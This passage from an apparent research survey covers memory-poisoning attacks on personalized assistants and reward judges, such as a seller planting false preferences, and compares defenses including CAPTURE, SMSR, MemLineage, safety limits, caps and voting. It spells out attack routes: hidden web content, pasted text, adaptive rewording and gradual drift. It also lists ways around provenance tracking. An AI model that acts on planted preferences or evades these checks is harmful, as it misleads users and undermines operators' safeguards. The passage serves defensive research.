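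The comparison systems included one that favors recent entries, one called StateMem that replaces an old preference whenever a new one contradicts it, and a source filter that accepts preferences only from the user's own messages. A fourth, the matched Transformer, is a more standard neural network trained on the same labeled examples as CAPTURE. It could also ask questions and quarantine claims.

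| System | Poisoning | Adherence to genuine changes | Harmless remarks wrongly saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent entries first | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| StateMem | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Source filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Matched Transformer | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Poisoning is the share of attacks in which the false preference entered usable memory and then changed an answer. Adherence is the share of genuine preference changes that the answers reflected. CAPTURE had less poisoning and higher adherence than the source filter, so the filter's level of protection was possible with less loss of adaptation. Favoring recent entries gave slightly better adherence than CAPTURE but let more than half the attacks succeed.

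The theorem's error rates are for accepting or rejecting a claim, while these percentages depend on the final answers and come from separate sets of attacks and genuine changes. The source filter had 20.0% poisoning and failed to follow 25.9% of genuine changes, so its total of 45.9% can be below the theorem's 66% limit without contradicting it. The 480 matched pairs are a harder test because the two kinds of claim are deliberately similar.

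Most of CAPTURE's advantage over StateMem seems to come from training on labeled examples. The matched Transformer accounts for 18.9 of the 23.3 points by which CAPTURE reduced poisoning. The remaining 4.4 points (95% interval 1.9 to 7.0) come from CAPTURE's layered memory and its treatment of time. A developer could get much of the benefit from a simpler design, given suitable training data.

Removing the gate from CAPTURE raised poisoning by 22 points, removing source information raised it by 14, and removing questions raised it by 5. Removing the three layers raised it by only 3.3 points but cut adherence by 5.4. The layers mainly help users who want different things in different settings. When a user switched between two settings, CAPTURE correctly narrowed the preference 71% of the time, compared with 4% for StateMem.

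### Text the user pastes in

Poisoning rates differ widely between kinds of attack, which the averages don't show. The benchmark used three kinds in equal numbers: claims hidden in outside content, claims that had got into a summary, and claims that users had unknowingly pasted into the chat.

| System | Hidden in outside content | Poisoned summary | Pasted by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent entries first | 56.8% | 48.7% | 49.2% |
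| StateMem | 30.0% | 32.4% | 42.0% |
| Source filter | 4.8% | 11.6% | 43.6% |
| CAPTURE | 7.0% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

The source filter was the best defense against hidden claims, but it failed badly when the text arrived in the user's own message. Pasted text was also CAPTURE's main weakness and accounted for about half of the attacks that got past it. The pre-filled links that Microsoft found on company websites would presumably get past a source filter in the same way.

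Memory systems may attribute a preference to the wrong user even when its source is correctly labeled. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents read posts in which another agent truthfully quoted its own user's preferences and labeled them as that user's. Memory systems often recorded these preferences as belonging to the reading agent's user.

Another 21% of the successful attacks on CAPTURE repeated a small change over many turns, which looks much like a person gradually changing their mind. Hossain and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. When CAPTURE misjudged genuine changes, it was mostly because users hinted at a new preference without stating it. CAPTURE might therefore ignore a real buyer who only hints at a change, while the seller could succeed by being patient and explicit.

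### Attackers who adapt

The attacks so far were not designed specifically against CAPTURE. An adaptive attacker with a copy of CAPTURE's released weights reworded each claim to make the gate more likely to accept it. This raised CAPTURE's poisoning rate from 11.5% to 24.7%. The source filter's rate was 22.1%. The 2.6-point difference has a 95% interval from −1.9 to 7.2, so it is unclear which is safer against this attacker. CAPTURE still followed more genuine changes than the source filter did.

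The test probably overstates how well the source filter works. The attacker could change only a claim's wording, not its source or timing, and a filter that looks only at the source should be largely unaffected by wording. Someone who knew about the filter would try to get every claim into the user's own messages, where 43.6% of attacks succeeded even without special wording. With adaptive wording, 38.1% of pasted claims succeeded against CAPTURE. Getting a user to paste a claim takes more luck than hiding it on a page, but the theorem allows the attacker to choose the route, which the attacker in this test couldn't do.

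Hossain and colleagues also recruited twelve outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers wrote 240 attacks without seeing CAPTURE or the benchmark's examples. CAPTURE's poisoning rate against these attacks was 18.3%, still the lowest of the five systems, compared with 22.5% for the matched Transformer and 26.3% for the source filter. But CAPTURE's rate was well above the 11.5% on the researchers' own attacks, which suggests that the benchmark somewhat overstates how well the defense works.

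### Tests on other histories

A system trained on simulated conversations may learn the quirks of the simulation, so the researchers also tested CAPTURE on HorizonBench without retraining it. CAPTURE updated outdated preferences about as well as the system that favors recent entries (0.78 against 0.79) and resolved contradictions better (0.72 against 0.58). These scores aren't HorizonBench's main measures, so they can't be compared with the 52.8% accuracy above. HorizonBench also contains no attacks.

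In a second test, 40 people used a plain assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. The researchers then replayed these histories to each system, inserting six attacks into each history.

| System | Poisoning, with 95% interval | Answers preferred to those of an unpersonalized assistant |
|---|---|---|
| StateMem | 28% (20 to 36) | 63.0% |
| Source filter | 15% (9 to 22) | 58.5% |
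| Matched Transformer | 17% (11 to 24) | 65.8% |
| CAPTURE | 12% (7 to 18) | 67.5% |

CAPTURE had the best result on both measures, but its poisoning rate was close to the source filter's and the intervals overlap widely. The replay also made CAPTURE's task easier, because it answered CAPTURE's questions with labels that participants had already provided and treated those labels as always correct. No participant saw an attack or had to decide whether to confirm a planted preference, so the study doesn't show how well questions would protect real people.

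### Does the scoring model read the false memory?

CAPTURE drafts eight answers and uses a reward model to help choose one. According to the appendix, each system scores answers for usefulness "under its own retrieved memory state". This makes the reward model a kind of personalized judge, and a false preference that gets past the gate can reach it. CAPTURE also has a separate safety model, which doesn't read the memory.

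The attack results still don't measure how much a false memory changes the scores. The model that drafted the eight answers read the same memory, so either the drafting or the scoring could have made the final answer follow a planted preference. If all eight drafts left out the side effects, even a judge with a perfect record couldn't have chosen one that mentioned them.

One experiment did isolate the scoring by having every system rank the same 32 prewritten answers after a genuine change of preference. A separate model, given the user's true preference, then measured regret, or how much less useful the top-ranked answer was than the best safe one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average regret was 0.08 with a perfect memory, 0.27 with CAPTURE, 0.34 with the source filter and 0.44 with no personalization. This is fairly direct evidence that what gets into memory affects a personalized judge's choices,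 and that blocking genuine changes makes those choices worse. The researchers didn't repeat the ranking with planted preferences.

The poisoning rates may also understate how often a false preference could reach a judge, because they leave out planted claims that entered usable memory without changing an answer. With those claims included, 18.8% of ordinary attacks and 34.4% of adaptive attacks got into CAPTURE's usable memory.

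## Which defenses limit the damage without ending personalization?

Even CAPTURE's gate lets some false preferences through, so operators also need defenses that limit the damage from false preferences that get through. A judge that never reads user records can't be misled by false ones, but it gives everyone the same verdicts, so any other defense has to preserve some personalization.

### Filtering text before storage

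Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on text meant to poison memory. Some attacks had a recognizable pattern, such as a command to remember something or a claim repeated many times. Others looked like ordinary facts or records of past tasks.

| Filter | Attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks with a pattern detected | Ordinary-looking attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
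| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters, still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks, such as the capsule seller's false preference. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for ordinary-looking ones to 47%, but its false alarm rate rose to 5.3%. If 10 in 10,000 texts contained such an attack, the retrained filter would catch about five of them and block about 530 harmless texts. The user would have to repeat any genuine preferences in those harmless texts.

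A filter also has to check the text that contains the attack. Leong ran 5,040 tests of six defenses on agents using nine open-weight models. Two of the defenses checked only the user's messages, but the planted instruction arrived in a document. Small models that checked retrieved documents let it through. Three frontier models flagged the same text, but it was an order to forward email to a stranger, which is easier to recognize than a preference for product names. Adding explicit security rules to the agent's instructions did little to stop the attack, which still succeeded in 77.8% of runs.

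*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) argues that no filter that looks only at content can guarantee protection. An attacker can always write a fluent, relevant passage around a false claim, and a filter that accepts such passages will accept that one too. A filter that rejected everything would block the attack, but it would leave nothing to personalize with.

### Recording where entries come from

The alternative is to check where an entry came from. In SMSR, a server uses a secret key to compute a code from each entry's text, session and time. When the assistant searches its memory, it ignores entries without a valid code. This stops an attacker who writes directly to the database. Sharma tested SMSR on an assistant that answered questions about a fictional company's policies. Such attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without SMSR and never succeeded with it. The assistant answered 90% of ordinary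 questions correctly with or without SMSR.

Signatures don't stop the capsule seller, because the assistant writes the seller's entry itself and signs it like any other. In Sharma's tests, signed false entries still succeeded at least 93% of the time. Signing also makes personalization harder. Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates all older memories. A personalized judge would then lose the user's history several times a year unless the operator signed the old entries again, including any false ones.

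*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tracks what each entry came from as well as who wrote it. Suppose the assistant reads the seller's page, writes a note about the buyer, and later turns the note into a sentence in a profile. A system that checks only signatures treats the profile sentence as the assistant's own work. MemLineage links the sentence to the note and the note to the page, and gives each link a weight for the source's influence on the new text. If every weight is above a threshold, the page's "external" label passes to the profile sentence. The system then refuses sensitive actions, such as sending money, that rely on labeled entries.

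In scripted tests, MemLineage blocked all three kinds of memory attack, while signatures alone blocked one. The scripts fixed the attacker's moves in advance, so these results show that the mechanism works as designed but don't estimate a success rate. In small tests with live models, GPT-5.3-codex sent an email the attacker wanted in 5 of 20 runs without a defense and in none of 20 with MemLineage. Checking eight retrieved entries took less than a millisecond.

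Ouyang and Hou also looked for ways around their own system, and found three:

- **Leaving out the source.** If the assistant writes a note without recording what it had read, there is no link for the label to follow.
- **Diluting the source.** With a threshold of 0.3, the label survived when the page's weight was 0.5 but disappeared when it was 0.2.
- **Rewriting repeatedly.** If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker, the fifth has a weight of 0.22, and the label is gone.

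Stricter settings blocked all three. But the setting that dealt with missing sources also blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which the user had directly asked the assistant to remember an instruction.

MemLineage would need a change to protect a judge, because it lets models read labeled entries and blocks only sensitive actions. A judge that read the seller's preference could still give the advertisement a higher score because of it. The operator could have the judge ignore labeled entries or give them less weight, though Ouyang and Hou did not test this.

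How much the judge would lose depends on how the system stores the record. If the system keeps separate notes, the judge would lose one note, but if it keeps a single summary of 50 conversations, one web page could put the external label on the whole summary. Ouyang and Hou found a similar problem with actions in one test, where a rule that blocked every action with untrusted text nearby prevented all 13 legitimate tasks. Tracking the source of each value separately, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, allowed nine of the tasks and still blocked every value from the attacker. For a judge, the equivalent would be a profile that records a source for each sentence.

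### Voting over random samples of memory

The second part of SMSR targets false entries that carry a valid signature. The assistant retrieves the 20 most relevant entries, draws five at random and answers the question from those. It does this five times. A separate model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the assistant returns an answer with the most common label.

One planted entry among 20 has a 25% chance of appearing in any sample of five. The chance that it appears in at least three of the five samples is

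10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104,

so the attack should succeed at most 10.4% of the time, even if the model always believes the planted entry when it sees it. Sharma compared such bounds with measured success rates, using 450 trials for each measurement.

| Planted entries | Bound with 20 candidates | Measured | Bound with 10 genuine entries plus the planted ones | Measured |
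|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | Not tested | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | Not tested | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The protection works well against one planted false entry in a large memory but is nearly useless against three in a small one. Keeping the bound near 10% takes 21 candidates for one such entry, 39 for two and 57 for three. New users would get the least help, though their short histories already make them easier targets.

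In a more realistic test, the attacker used only ordinary conversation to get the assistant to write the false entry itself. Voting reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85% and required ten model calls per question instead of one.

The guarantee has a gap because its proof assumes that a malicious answer needs at least three of the five votes to win. With three labels, two malicious answers could tie for first place if the other three votes split two to one between the other two labels. The measured rates still stayed close to the bounds, although a variant of the attack with reworded entries slightly exceeded them.

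A judge that chooses between answers A and B could use this method without the labeling step, because its verdicts are already votes. But some samples containing only the buyer's genuine history might also lead the judge to choose B, by chance or by mistake. Two samples with the planted entry and one without could then give B a majority, so the 10.4% bound would no longer hold.

Sharma also tested a simpler defense modeled on a system called A-MemGuard. The assistant answers once with its memory and once without it, and if the answers disagree, it uses the one without. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against this defense and 8.0% against SMSR. The simpler method probably did better in this test, since the margins of error barely overlap, though Sharma calls the two comparable. It would be a poor choice for a personalized judge, because it would discard the judge's record of the user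 whenever that record changed the verdict, which is the only time the record matters.

Leong went further and removed the tool that agents use to recall stored facts. The attack then failed completely with eight of the nine models in the main experiment. For a judge, removing this tool would amount to not reading the record.

### Scoring safety separately

If one personal score covers both usefulness and safety, a false record can trade safety away. In the earlier rubric example, the advertisement won once a planted note had replaced the criterion about side effects. CAPTURE avoids this because only its usefulness score depends on the memory, while its separate safety model scores risk without it. The assistant discards every draft with a risk above a fixed limit of 0.35 and chooses the remaining one with the highest value of

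usefulness − 2 × risk.

If no draft remains, the assistant refuses to answer.

In an invented example, the balanced answer, A, has a usefulness of 0.6 and a risk of 0.05, for a total of 0.5. Answer C tells the buyer to take the capsules together with prescribed sleeping pills, and its risk is 0.5. If a false record raised C's usefulness to 2.0, its total would be 1.0 and it would beat A, but the safety limit removes C before the totals are compared. The advertisement, B, has a risk of 0.2 and passes the limit. If a false record raised its usefulness to 1.2, its total would be 0.8 and it would beat A. A fixed safety limit therefore stops high-risk answers but not a biased recommendation that looks harmless.

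In tests where the user's wishes conflicted with safety, Hossain and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with the limit and three times as often without it. Removing the limit also raised adherence to genuine preference changes by 4.0 points, which means the limit blocks some answers that users really want. Both effects came from how the system chose answers, since it stored the same preferences with and without the limit.

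Memory still affects safety when the limit is fixed. All the systems that Hossain and colleagues compared used the same safety model and the same limit, but attacks succeeded 13.5% of the time against the system that favors recent entries. This is probably because a poisoned memory leads the assistant to write worse drafts, and the safety model misses some of them.

Other personalized judges don't yet have such a limit. Cai and colleagues say Meta Reward Modeling doesn't enforce safety constraints. They propose the shared safety filter mentioned earlier and global constraints on training the shared parts of the judge, but they test neither. The filter looks like the better protection against a false record. Training constraints affect the shared functions and every user's starting weights, but the judge then adjusts those weights to the user's pairs, and false pairs could push them out of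 the safe range. A filter acts after that adjustment, and the operator can update it without retraining the judge.

### When safety depends on the person

A single limit for everyone also misses some risks. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) studies systems that recommend films and games in conversation. In its opening example, someone wants a film for an eight-year-old girl about a woman who fights monsters, and mentions a severe phobia of firearms. *Coraline* would be a better choice than *Resident Evil*, which fits the plot but features firearms. There is no reason for a general filter to block *Resident Evil* for most adults.

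Their method scores a film's risk separately for each sensitivity, such as an aversion to gore. Published content guides rate the film from 0 to 3 in five categories, including violence and frightening scenes. The risk is a weighted average of these ratings, divided by 3 to give a score from 0 to 1. For example, with invented weights of 0.7 for violence and 0.3 for frightening scenes, a film rated 3 and 2 in those categories has a risk of (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2) / 3 = 0.9. Some triggers, such as needles or an animal's death, set the risk to 1 regardless of the average.

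Hao and colleagues trained recommenders to respect these scores, which reduced violations by up to 96.5% compared with the baseline that made the best recommendations. They did not test what happens when an attacker falsifies the sensitivities.

Personal safety needs have to come from the user record, so an attacker could target them too. A sensible rule would let the record make the safety limit stricter for a user but never looser. A false note that the buyer doesn't mind risk would then have no effect on the limit. Deleting the record of a genuine phobia would still do harm, so the system should ask the user before it removes or replaces such an entry.

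Even additions can be dangerous. The seller could plant a note saying that the buyer gets panic attacks from reading lists of side effects. A judge that treated this as a safety need would reject the balanced answer and leave the advertisement. The operator could require essential warnings regardless of the user's profile and let the note affect only how the answer words them.

### Capping the personal part of a score

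Scoring safety separately doesn't solve the problem of the harmless-looking advertisement. An operator could also limit how far any record can move a score. The bound below is an illustration that follows from arithmetic, and no study discussed here tests it on a personalized judge.

Let s be the shared score, which is the same for everyone, and let p be the personal adjustment:

r(x, y | z) = s(x, y) + p(x, y | z), with p always between −c and +c.

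The worst a false record can do is lower A's score by c and raise B's by c. The margin between them is then

r(A) − r(B) ≥ s(A) − s(B) − 2c.

If A's shared lead is greater than 2c, no record can make B win, no matter how many false entries it contains or how well the attacker wrote them.

In the first example of a judge's scores, A had 2.0 and B had 0.5 before any personalization, a lead of 1.5. A cap of 0.5 guarantees that A keeps a lead of at least 0.5, and so at least a 62% chance of being preferred. But that example also included a user who really did like short answers with a product name. This user's history lowered A by 0.9 and raised B by 1.0, so B won 1.5 to 1.1. With the cap, A would win 1.5 to 1.0, and the judge would give this user the wrong answer every time. A cap of 1.0 would preserve this preference, but it would also let the seller imitate it.

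The cap limits genuine and false preferences alike, so choosing its size means deciding how much a record should matter. The cap could vary by subject, for example small for health questions and large for writing style, where a false preference does less harm. An attacker can still sway close decisions under any cap, and the cap doesn't help if the shared score already favors the advertisement or if fake accounts have poisoned that score.

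A judge that reads a profile in its prompt doesn't give separate shared and personal scores. The operator could score each answer with and without the profile, treat the difference as the personal adjustment, and cap it. This would double the number of scoring calls.

### Letting parts of the history vote

A vote among separate parts of the history can protect a verdict from a limited number of false entries, however strong they are. This bound is also an illustration. SMSR uses a related form of voting, but its samples overlap and its guarantee is probabilistic.

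Suppose the buyer has 27 past pairs. The operator divides them into nine groups of three, and the judge compares A and B nine times, reading a different group each time. The judge picks A eight times and B once, a gap of seven votes.

Each planted pair belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Changing a vote from A to B narrows the gap by two, so three planted pairs can narrow it by at most six, and A still wins by at least five votes to four. Four planted pairs in different groups could make B win five to four. In general, r planted entries can't reverse a gap greater than 2r.

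The result depends on keeping the groups separate. If the operator sorted pairs by date and cut the list into equal parts, one insertion could move many pairs into different groups and change several votes. A fixed rule that assigns each pair based on its own content avoids this. A bigger problem is that the assistant may copy a planted entry, and the copies could spread across the groups. The operator would need records like MemLineage's to keep an entry and everything derived from it together. A summary of the whole history can't go into the vote, because one false entry could affect the summary that every group reads.

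Voting makes the judges much less personalized. Each judge in the example sees three pairs, and in the label-reversal experiments, small judges could learn very little from four. After Cai and colleagues removed the least active PRISM participants, the rest averaged six conversations, too few to fill nine groups. With so little data, most groups would probably repeat the shared verdict.

Voting would weaken personalization most for rare preferences. If only two of the buyer's pairs show that they want short answers while driving, those pairs can change at most two votes, the same as two planted pairs. A buyer who really changed their mind would also need at least four new pairs to overturn the eight-to-one vote. Fewer, larger groups would personalize better, but the gap between the votes could never be as large, so with three groups even a unanimous vote tolerates only one planted pair.

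### Protecting the parts that users share

Caps and votes protect an individual user's verdicts, but attackers can still use fake accounts to poison the judge's training data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* considers an attacker who watches a model learn from a stream of feedback and chooses each false example in response. Each example in the stream has a fixed chance, such as 2%, of coming from the attacker. The method calculates an upper limit on the long-run damage any such attacker can do, and developers can use this limit to choose safer training settings.

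For a simple linear model, each training step has the form

new weights = (1 − ησ) × old weights + η × example.

Here η is the step size, and σ controls how strongly training pulls the weights toward zero. The method scales every example to a length of at most 1 and leaves out the last term if the model already handles the example well. One false example can therefore push the weights by no more than η, and the length of the weight vector can never exceed 1/σ. Raising σ from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers that maximum from 100 to 20. The same pull weakens what the model learns from honest users, so the method balances accuracy on clean data against protection in the worst case.

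In tests on image classification, attackers who controlled 1% to 5% of the examples always did less damage than the calculated limit. In another experiment, poor settings could leave a reward model much more vulnerable. That model was trained on HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness. It applied one standard to everyone and learned only a linear score on top of fixed text features. The paper leaves deep networks to future work, so developers couldn't use its method directly to certify the summarizer in PLUS or a model like P-GenRM.

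### Repairing the record

After an attack, someone has to find the false entry. Hossain and colleagues describe CAPTURE as letting users see, revise and delete every entry in its memory, but they did not test whether people spot false entries. Showing the source of each entry would probably help. The buyer might overlook "prefers named products" in a long list, but would have more reason to question it if the list showed that it came from a seller's web page.

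Deleting the entry may not be enough, because copies and summaries may still contain the preference. A record of what each entry came from would let the operator find these too. The original document must also be removed. When Leong took away agents' ability to recall stored facts, three hosted models found the planted document again and rebuilt the instruction from it, and the attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. An assistant that still has access to the seller's page could save the false preference again after the buyer deletes it.

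Rollback, which restores an earlier copy of the memory, is simpler but cruder. If the seller planted the preference in March and the buyer noticed in June, going back to March would also erase three months of genuine preferences. Sharma suggests that a log of signed entries would help operators detect and roll back false ones, but does not test this. If the log also recorded each entry's source, the operator could remove only the false entry and everything derived from it.

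The operator then has to rebuild the judge's profile, vector or weights from the remaining entries, and retrain or restore any shared model that learned from the false entry. Until that is done, the judge could score the buyer's answers without the record.

None of the studies discussed here measures how well deletion or rollback restores a judge's verdicts. Researchers could test this fairly easily by poisoning a record, repairing it, and comparing the judge's scores with those it gives using a copy that was never poisoned.

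### An audit that counts both kinds of mistake

CAPTURE includes an audit that could be adapted for judges. For each memory the assistant cites as a reason for its answer, the system removes that memory, regenerates the answer and measures how much the usefulness score changes. If the answer stays the same, the system drops the memory from its explanation. Hossain and colleagues found that turning the audit off lowered the accuracy of the explanations from 0.79 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Regenerating answers uses the most computing resources of any part of the system.

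Auditing a judge should be cheaper, because it only has to score existing text. The operator would keep answers A and B fixed and score them:

- with the full record;
- with no record;
- with the full record minus one entry, repeated for each entry.

The earlier example, with eight genuine pairs worth 0.1 each and four planted pairs worth −0.2 each, shows why all three are necessary. The margin was −0.2 without any history, and with the full record it is −0.2 + 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.2. The planted pairs have canceled out the genuine ones, but someone comparing only those two scores could conclude that the history has no effect.

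Removing one planted pair raises the margin to zero, and removing one genuine pair lowers it to −0.3. Single removals therefore show which way each pair shifts the margin, but none of them makes A win, so the operator should also remove entries in groups, such as everything that came from one website. Removing all four planted pairs together raises the margin to 0.6.

An entry can have a large effect and still be true. A genuine allergy, for example, might change more verdicts than anything else in the record. The operator can use the audit to choose which entries to trace or ask about, but the audit shouldn't delete them automatically. CAPTURE's own audit gives less weight to memories that the system retrieves repeatedly without any effect on the answer. This reduces clutter, but a planted preference that changes answers would keep its weight.

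To compare defenses, the operator also needs test users whose real preferences are known and a set of false entries to plant. Two measurements matter:

- **Harmful reversals:** the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer with the genuine record but a harmful or biased one after the false entries go in.
- **Lost genuine preferences:** among the questions on which the genuine record correctly changed the verdict, the share on which it no longer does so once the defense is on.

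A defense should be judged by both the share of harmful reversals it prevents and the share of genuine preferences it loses. A judge that ignores all records has no harmful reversals but loses every genuine preference. Ignoring the record on a random half of the questions would halve the harmful reversals and lose half of the genuine preferences. A cap, a vote or a source filter is useful only if it does better than ignoring records at random. For example, a cap that prevents 60% of harmful reversals but loses 70% of genuine preferences is worse than ignoring the record on a random 60% of questions, which would prevent as many reversals and lose only 60% of the preferences.

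Tests of these defenses should use entries planted by an attacker who knows which defense is in place. Against a cap, this attacker would choose questions on which the shared scores are close. Against a vote, they would spread a few entries across different groups. Against a source filter, they would try to get the buyer to paste the text into the chat.
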